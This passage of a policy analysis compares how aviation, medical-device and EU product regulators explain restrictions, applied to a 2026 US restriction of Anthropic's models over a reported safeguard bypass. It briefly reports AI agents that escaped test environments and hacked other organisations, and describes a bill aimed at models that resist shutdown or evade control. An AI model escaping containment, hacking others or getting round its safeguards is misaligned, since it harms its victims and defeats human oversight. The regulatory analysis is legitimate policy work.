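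On this timetable, a company could wait about five weeks for a decision, longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was off the market. But it would receive written grounds on the first day and a hearing within about two weeks.

The order only has to state the grounds, so the company may not get the evidence. The FDA can also change the timetable, or refuse a hearing if the company's request raises no genuine and substantial issue of fact. A company that hasn't seen the test results may struggle to raise one. Medtech Insight's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* calls the procedure a "rarely used provision", so it is hard to know how well it works in practice.

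The FDA also has to consider the harm a recall could do. It can't order a recall from hospitals if it finds that removing the device would be riskier than leaving it in use, unless the hospitals can replace it immediately with an equivalent. Lutnick's first letter had no such exception, and the cyber defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to the model for two weeks.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737-9

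On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the cabin rapidly lost pressure, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Orders Grounding of Some MAX 9 Airplanes*. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, grounded every 737-9 with such a plug. It used an emergency airworthiness directive, an order that binds the owners and operators of a type of aircraft as soon as they receive it.

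The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) is three pages long. The agency described the accident and warned that another door plug could come off and injure people or make the pilots lose control. It identified the affected aircraft and barred them from flying until operators had inspected and repaired them using a method approved by a named FAA office. It allowed special flights without cabin pressure, and gave the name, phone number and email address of a manager who could answer questions.

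The FAA didn't say why the plug had come off. It only had to conclude that the same unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Officials who restrict an AI model can likewise describe what the model did before anyone knows the cause.

The grounding began before anyone outside the FAA could comment, but the paperwork continued for weeks.

| Date in January 2024 | What happened |
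|---|---|
| 5 | A door plug comes off in flight |
| 6 | The FAA issues the emergency directive |
| 8 | Boeing writes to the FAA and drafts a message to operators. The FAA sends Boeing a letter that it later replaces |
| 11 | Boeing writes to the FAA again |
| 12 | The FAA issues the directive as a formal rule |
| 18 | The FAA publishes the rule and opens it to comments for 45 days |
| 23 | Boeing submits revised inspection instructions |
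| 24 | The FAA approves the instructions |

In its formal rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), the FAA had to justify skipping the usual comment period. It relied on an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act for cases where prior comment is impracticable or against the public interest, and wrote that the danger to passengers and crew met that test. Congress has exempted export controls from this part of the Act, so Lutnick didn't have to give a similar justification.

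The FAA also committed to posting a summary of every substantive phone call or conversation about the rule, and to keeping marked business secrets out of the public file. Similar records of the calls on 12 June 2026 would have settled much of the argument about what officials told Amodei. The FAA could have kept technical secrets out of those summaries in the same way.

The directive was weakest on how the grounding would end. On 6 January operators knew which office would approve an inspection method, but no approved method existed. Boeing wrote the instructions, and the FAA found in its *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* that they provided an acceptable level of safety and would return the plug to its "type design", the approved design that all aircraft of the type must match. Operators who had used an earlier version had to do additional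 inspections.

The FAA took 18 days to settle on the repair method, as long as the restriction on Fable 5 lasted. In both cases the company worked out the repair and the government approved it. But the FAA stated the danger, the required action and the responsible office in writing on the first day, and on the last day it explained in writing why it accepted the repair. The Commerce Department did not publicly provide either statement.

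The FAA had an easier job in one respect, because everyone could see the aircraft was missing a panel and describing it helped nobody do harm. Officials would have to be more careful when describing a bypass, but they could still tell a developer in an order that its model writes attack code when users ask for a test of a patch, and send the prompts separately.

### The EU's general rules for products

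Under Article 16 of the EU regulation on market surveillance (EUR-Lex, 2024), the national authorities that check products must normally first tell the company to remove the risk or correct the breach within a set period, for example by changing the product or warning users. If the company fails to do so or the risk persists, the authorities make sure that the product is taken off the market or its sale is restricted.

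Regulators can withdraw a product that presents a serious risk if no other measure would eliminate the risk. Under Article 19 of the EU Market Surveillance Regulation, they must base that decision on a risk assessment that considers the nature of the hazard and how likely it is.

Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires the authority to state the "exact grounds" for any measure. The authority must send the measure to the company without delay and explain how to appeal and by when. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard.

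If the matter is too urgent to hear the company first, the authority can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The exception covers only the timing of the hearing, so even in an emergency the authority must state its exact grounds.

The regulation doesn't define "exact grounds". An authority could probably provide them by describing the defect precisely, without handing over the test data, so Article 18 seems to require less disclosure of evidence than the American rule for cars.

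### How the EU AI Act applies to models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The Commission says these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. That was too late for it to use them in the dispute over Fable 5.

The Commission's AI Office can test a model to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), or when the developer's own information isn't enough to establish whether it is following the Act. An alert from a panel of scientific experts can prompt such a test. The Act's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, requires the office's request for access to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. This requirement doesn't oblige the office to tell the developer what it finds.

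The European Commission added detailed rules in July with its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the source code, the model's weights and any other access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's tests where necessary to protect their integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the developer from studying the tests and preparing for them. But the developer could also use those logs to recover the prompts behind a reported bypass. Without them, it would depend on what the Commission chose to share, and the rules on evaluations don't require the Commission to send it the results.

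Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with its basic obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", so a developer could have a weaker claim to see the evaluation results when the Commission requests this more severe measure.

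The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, but doesn't have to. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare there are no further grounds for action. This is the closest the Act comes to setting criteria for lifting a restriction, since the developer would know what it had to do to end the matter.

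Developers also get the rights in Article 18 of the product regulation, with any necessary adjustments, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The provision of the AI Act that grants these rights does not also apply the regulation's rules on the sequence of corrective action (Article 16) or risk assessment (Article 19).

Article 18 may not cover everything the Commission can do under Article 93. It applies to a "measure, decision or order", whereas Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, and the Commission could argue that a request is none of these. The developer would have a good argument that such a request is in effect an order, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring one among the grounds for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

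On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to Articles 92 and 93.

### Emergencies and fines under the 2026 rules

The implementing regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, but only in cases that are urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a provisional (prima facie) finding that the developer has broken the Act.

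Article 18 should apply to an interim measure because the measure is a decision. It is less clear whether the article applies to requests. Under Article 18, the Commission could impose an interim measure before hearing the developer, but it would have to state its exact grounds and review the measure promptly afterwards.

Those grounds would also have to identify an infringement. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it would be hard to read it as requiring them to prevent every bypass of a safeguard. To restrict a model over a bypass, the Commission would therefore have to explain what the developer had failed to do, not just show that an attack succeeded.

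A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings about fines, and a ban on sales goes some way beyond such arrangements. The Commission could answer that an urgent measure is part of running those proceedings effectively.

A developer facing a fine has clearer rights. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. Once it has the findings, the developer can ask to see the documents they mention, with other people's business secrets removed. It can't see the file before the findings arrive, which may be long after the Commission has asked it to change or withdraw the model.

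The Commission generally gives the unredacted file only to a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass on its contents. This helps a developer contest a fine but helps less with fixing the model, because the engineers who would train a new classifier work for the developer and would have to rely on the redacted documents. Developers have no right of access to the Commission's internal documents and correspondence, although the Commission can disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. Test notes could therefore be disclosed or withheld.

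Outsiders who report a vulnerability to the Commission can't keep their reports entirely from the developer, because anyone who voluntarily submits documents for these proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to those documents under the rules. If a company in Amazon's position submitted a research paper about a rival's safeguards, it would have to expect the rival or its outside experts to see it.

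### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

In early December 2026 the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that these could begin in December or January. They would concern incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

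The Commission has so far only requested information. It sent each company two requests and had received their answers by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office acted on the advice of its scientific panel and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

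Some lawyers think the EU AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission doesn't apply the rules during tests, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

These cases would be a poor test of whether the Commission shares technical evidence, because both companies disclosed the incidents themselves and know more about them than the Commission does. They could show how much of its file the Commission opens to the companies. The companies may not see the scientific panel's advice, even if it affects the outcome, because the right of access also excludes the panel's internal documents.

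### What product law takes for granted

The regimes differ most in how much evidence the maker gets.

| Regime | What the regulator must disclose | To whom | When the maker can answer | What changes in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | The information behind the initial decision | The maker, and the public subject to confidentiality | Before the final decision | Nothing in section 30118 |
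| US medical devices | The grounds for the finding and which device it concerns | The company named in the order | In a consultation beforehand, then at a hearing, normally within 10 working days | The FDA can change the hearing timetable |
| US aircraft | The unsafe condition, the aircraft affected and the required action | Owners and operators, then the public | In the 737-9 case, for 45 days after publication | The order takes effect on receipt, before any comments |
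| EU products | The exact grounds and how to appeal | The company | At least 10 working days beforehand | The hearing comes afterwards, followed by a prompt review |
| EU AI Act, restriction of a model | The exact grounds, if Article 18 covers requests | The developer | As for EU products, on the same condition | The Commission can block sales on a provisional finding |
| EU AI Act, fines | Preliminary findings and the documents they mention | The developer, with fuller access for outside experts | At least 21 days to reply | No special rule for the findings |

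These duties work well partly because the regulator and the maker already agree on a lot. US vehicle law, for example, provides for published safety standards and certification that vehicles meet them, as listed in the contents of the U.S. Code (2022). If a regulator says that a car's brakes fail a standard, the maker can look up the standard and repeat the test. A developer told only that its safeguards are inadequate has no such standard to consult.

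No government has published a maximum acceptable success rate for bypasses of a model's safeguards. The EU comes closest with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of the relevant developers have signed. The code helps them assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how often a bypass may work before the Commission can restrict a model.

Even where there is no standard, the Department of Transportation can act against a defect, but somebody then has to show that the defect exists. EU law provides for accredited public laboratories that test products for the authorities. For AI models, the European Commission can appoint independent experts, and it has invited bids for work on evaluating AI agents. The closest American equivalent is CAISI.

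The definition of a defect is the hardest thing to carry over to AI. The FAA could compare each door plug with an approved design and tell operators to restore it to that design. An AI model has no comparable approved design, its safeguards fail at a certain rate, and how much a failure matters depends on what other models can do. EU product authorities may not call a product a serious risk merely because safer ones are available. In June, however, both Anthropic and US officials based their arguments on comparisons with other models.

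An AI developer needs a fuller explanation than a carmaker does, because a carmaker can fill gaps in a short notice from the standards, test methods and designs it already has. Until AI developers have equivalents, officials would have to state in the notice which test they used, what result they got and what result they would accept.

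## When is it justified to restrict a model first and explain later?

Regulators who ground an aircraft or stop the sale of a medical device can act before the manufacturer replies, but they have to give their reasons at once. In June 2026, US officials restricted Anthropic's models within hours of first calling the company, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave no facts in his letter to justify the decision. An official can have a good reason to act before a developer answers but no good reason to withhold the evidence, though people who argue about the June decision often treat the two questions as one.

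### The case for acting first

Anyone with a subscription can use a bypass once they know it. If Amazon's technique had given Fable 5's users the full hacking ability of Mythos, the damage could have begun within hours, and fixing the model later would not have recovered stolen data. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its defences were ready.

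Officials also didn't trust Anthropic to deal with the problem. Sacks wrote that the administration imposed the control "reluctantly", after Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, which he found inconsistent with its lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident".

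A developer has a financial reason to play down a finding, and Anthropic's first description of Amazon's report left out the exploit code. But a company that is stalling and a company that doesn't know what officials mean will both ask for more information. Officials can tell them apart by sending the evidence, because a company that has it and still does nothing can no longer claim it didn't understand the finding.

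Officials might also delay an explanation because they fear a leak or learned of the bypass from a secret source. A working prompt is easy to copy, and an agency that discovered a technique by watching foreign hackers might alert them by describing it. Nobody in the administration has publicly given either reason for saying so little in June, but both could apply in another case.

### The case for disclosing first

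A developer can't repair or contest a flaw that officials haven't described. If the officials are mistaken, the restriction harms people who use the model for defence. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to find 271 bugs that it fixed in one Firefox release. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tested the model on live code, where it combined minor bugs and wrote code to check whether an attacker could exploit them. These examples better illustrate what defenders lost when Mythos 5 was restricted than when Fable 5 was, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked much of this work.

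The security experts who signed the open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director called it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders "without a good reason" and asked for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* (iTnews) reports that some signatories doubt that governments should regulate AI at all, but they agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making.

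Some of the harm may continue after a restriction ends. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts warn companies may remove bug-finding abilities from their models if they fear punishment for them. This is plausible, given the side effects of Anthropic's new classifier. Moussouris of Luta Security made a stronger claim, that no company could release a new frontier model under the government's approach, but later releases have proved her wrong.

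Critics also worry that officials can use an unexplained power selectively. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people should be able to learn the rules before officials enforce them, that officials should act only where they have clear authority, and that they should treat similar cases the same way. Under the last standard, it expected other companies with similar models to receive letters too.

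Officials' own statements make this hard to judge. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* reports that in the spring Sacks called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. By June, the official who spoke to Axios rated no other company's model as highly as Mythos. The official may have had newer test results, but the government hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't check. Anthropic wasn't the only target, though. By the end of June, officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

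When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he also reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for this and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. One of its two writers represented Legion, the Anthropic customer that sued over the restriction, but her description matches the passage she quotes from the letter. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* predicts that any future administration will be able to use the same tool against a company it finds inconvenient.

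Few of these critics oppose giving the government this power. Anthropic itself said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that national security requires discretion but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process", as quoted by Gold. She also argues that officials who avoid rules end up with more of them, much as procurement scandals in the 1980s led Congress to pass stricter laws.

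### Comply first, then demand proof

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks that the order was badly mistaken but that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when officials asked. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, he argues that companies should set a precedent of taking a model down while they sort out a security concern with the government, because the next company to insist that its model is safe may be wrong.

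*The Once And Future Fable #3* argues that the White House needs the ability to demand a withdrawal and should get some deference when it asserts an emergency, but that people must then examine its claims. It also proposes a way to run the harder test that nobody has published. People would use Amazon's technique on real software with a bug that only Mythos had exploited, without knowing where the bug was, while others tried with weaker models.

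Mowshowitz is sure that the test would find nothing, but he relies heavily on Moussouris, who had seen only Amazon's paper. His general position is more convincing than his certainty about this case. Its practical weakness is that a company that complies first loses customers every day, so officials are under less pressure than the company to settle the matter. Complying first is fair only if officials have to produce their evidence soon.

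### Comparing the costs

Officials can use a simple calculation to decide whether to restrict a model before explaining why. Suppose they think a reported flaw has probability q of being serious. They can restrict the model now, or wait T hours while the developer examines the evidence and restrict it only if the flaw is serious.

If the flaw is serious, it does harm H in each hour of waiting. If it isn't, a restriction costs users and the developer C for each of the D hours it lasts. Restricting first has the lower expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, when:

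q × H × T > (1 − q) × C × D

In an invented example, officials put the chance that a reported bypass of Heron, the fictional model, is serious at 10%. A serious bypass would do $10 million of harm an hour, a restriction would cost $1 million an hour, and the developer needs 24 hours to examine the evidence. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 × $10 million × 24, or $24 million. Whether that exceeds the cost of a mistaken restriction depends on how long officials take to discover the mistake.

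| How long a mistaken restriction lasts | Expected cost of restricting first | Cheaper choice | Restricting first becomes cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as with Fable 5 | $389 million | Wait | 64% |
| 48 hours | $43 million | Wait | 17% |
| 24 hours | $22 million | Restrict | 9% |

The answer flips in the last row because the officials send their evidence with the order. The developer still spends 24 hours examining it, but the model is offline during that time, and the officials lift the restriction as soon as the developer shows that they were wrong. T and D are then equal and cancel out, so officials only have to compare q × H with (1 − q) × C. If they restrict the model without sharing their evidence, the developer can't start looking for the mistake, and D grows. Officials who want to act quickly on weak evidence therefore have more reason to disclose it, because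 a mistake will do less harm.

A change in H can also reverse the answer. If attackers are already using the bypass and the harm is $200 million an hour, waiting costs $480 million, and restricting first is cheaper even if a mistake would last 18 days. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point is about $162 million an hour. Officials should therefore say whether they have evidence of active misuse.

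Officials can also reduce C by restricting less, for example by blocking one type of request or leaving the model available to users they have already approved. If a narrower restriction on Heron cost $100,000 an hour, an 18-day mistake would cost $39 million instead of $389 million. Waiting would still be slightly cheaper at 10%, but restricting first would be cheaper above 15%. In June, Lutnick chose a wide restriction that also covered Mythos 5 and its approved users.

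The formula's result depends on the figures put into it, and the two sides in June would have chosen very different ones. If Anthropic was right that other models gave the same help, H was close to zero and no restriction could do more good than harm. If the official who spoke to Axios was right about Mythos, H could have been enormous. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after a restriction begins, since attackers keep what they have stolen. Nor does it count the lasting damage from a mistaken restriction, such as customers moving to foreign models. A government that cares most about avoiding a rare catastrophe could reasonably restrict a model at a lower probability than the formula suggests.

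By most accounts, officials heard from Amazon the evening before they tried to reach Amodei. Mowshowitz points out that if they already had Amazon's paper, they could have forwarded it that night, and Anthropic would have had most of a working day to study it without delaying the restriction.

The restriction also seems to have outlasted some of the fear behind it. About a week after the letter, Trump told Axios he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, "not now, but a week ago, maybe", Gold reports. Lutnick kept Fable 5 restricted for roughly another 11 days. Trump was talking about the company, not the bypass, so his remark doesn't prove the danger had passed.

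### Can urgency justify silence?

Urgency is a good reason for an incomplete explanation. Officials who learn of a bypass in the morning may not know its success rate by the afternoon or have tried it on other models. They can still send the developer what they have, mark what they haven't checked, and add to it later.

Urgency is a poor reason to withhold the details of a vulnerability, because an official can attach a transcript to a restriction order in minutes. If the developer is stalling, officials have a reason to restrict the model, but they can tell the developer why at the same time. A developer that knows the details can also reduce the danger faster than officials can.

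Withholding details makes sense when the developer may be compromised. If officials suspect that a spy works there or that hackers can read its email, sending the prompts could deliver them to the spy or the hackers. Even then, officials could brief one or two senior people in person. There is no public sign that anyone had this concern about Anthropic in June, and officials wanted the company to work with them on a fix.

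Officials kept to the wording of export control law even when describing the order's purpose. Lutnick's letter barred foreigners from using the models. But when Amodei told him by phone that Anthropic would have to take Fable down, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. Stating that goal in the letter would not have exposed a source or helped an attacker.

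### Sharing evidence that has to stay secret

Secrecy is a separate problem from urgency, because some evidence will be just as sensitive a month later. Officials can share part of that evidence in several ways.

Showing classified vulnerability details to the developer's cleared employees helps the company contest a finding. It helps less with fixing the vulnerability, because those employees can't explain what they saw to colleagues without clearances, who may be the people training the classifier needed for the fix. Developers also employ many foreign engineers, who usually can't get a US clearance.

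An unclassified summary can reach those engineers, and it works well when the source is secret but the technique isn't. However, officials may make it too vague. "Foreign actors may be able to bypass the model's cyber safeguards" gives an engineer nothing to test. Officials can check a summary by asking whether someone who had read only that could reproduce the flaw.

A neutral technical reviewer could see the government's evidence and the developer's tests, then run the technique. The developer would have less need to send the evidence to its own expert, as Anthropic did with Moussouris, which would reduce the risk of a leak. If both sides had chosen the reviewer beforehand, officials would have less reason to dismiss the result.

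CAISI has the skills for this and already has agreements with the developers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, said he would be much more likely to believe in a serious threat if CAISI's head had consulted his team and asked for the restriction. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so a developer might not consider it neutral. Britain's AI Security Institute is independent of both sides, but Lutnick's letter barred it from using the models because it is foreign. According to posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for Britain and the administration refused.

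Amodei had proposed a different reviewer two days before the restriction. He called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model if the testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, concludes that Congress has to set the standards and process if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

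### Bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 would set up such a process, but they treat disclosure very differently. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Lutnick's letter of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
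|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act? | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA |
| What justifies an order? | An unacceptable risk of military intelligence use | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Does the developer get notice first? | No | Yes, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time | No |
| What evidence does it get? | None | The preliminary basis with the order, and everything the Secretary relied on at a hearing | None required |
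| What ends the order? | Another letter | Meeting criteria stated in the order, or a time limit | Not specified |
| How can the developer object? | By applying for a licence | At a hearing, then in court after a final order | By petition within 48 hours, and in the D.C. Circuit |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The order would have to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", state the criteria for lifting it, and describe any repair that would remove the danger. If the Secretary skipped advance notice, the developer would get a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports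 the order.

The bill also sets a high threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Help with weapons, including cyber weapons, counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Amazon's bypass wouldn't have qualified if Anthropic's tests were accurate, and officials who disagreed would have had to explain why in writing.

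The bill's gaps are mainly in its timing. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The bill guarantees access to the full evidence only in that hearing, so the prompts could arrive weeks after the order. A developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order sooner and must get an answer within 14 days, but in the Heron example, waiting would still be the better choice if a mistake lasted 14 days. Requiring officials to send their technical evidence with the order would fix much of this.

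Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A mistaken order that lasted 18 days would probably never reach a judge. The bill also doesn't explain how a developer would see classified evidence. It allows a classified annex only in reports to Congress.

The sponsors want the bill's process to be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military intelligence use, and a future Secretary could argue that a similar order rests on a different ground and falls outside the bill. A court might consider the real reason for the order, not just the stated one. The bill would be clearer if it covered any restriction based on a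 weakness in a model's safeguards.

The bill could also make surprises less likely. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent verifiers, who would send their assessments to the developer and the government at the same time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. These verifiers could serve as neutral reviewers, since there were none in June, but the developer would choose them. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on how independent the verifiers are from the industry.

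The AI Kill Switch Act is faster but gives a developer much less protection. The company would have to obey the order and would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration. CISA would then have five days to decide, and if it didn't answer, the petition would fail. Officials would have to report their reasons to Congress but not to the company, which might have to write its petition without knowing what to rebut.

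The bill wouldn't have covered the June case. It deals with models that resist shutdown, hide what they are doing, escape control or cause mass harm by acting in ways their makers didn't intend, and it excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Lieu argued in August that Congress had to pass it that year because AI models were already hacking other companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). When a model is attacking someone, stopping it within minutes is more important than giving its developer a detailed notice, but the developer's engineers would still need to know what officials had seen to find the cause.

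Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds that voters cared a lot about AI but that it is unclear what the new majority will do. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department can send another "is informed" letter under the same rules as in June.
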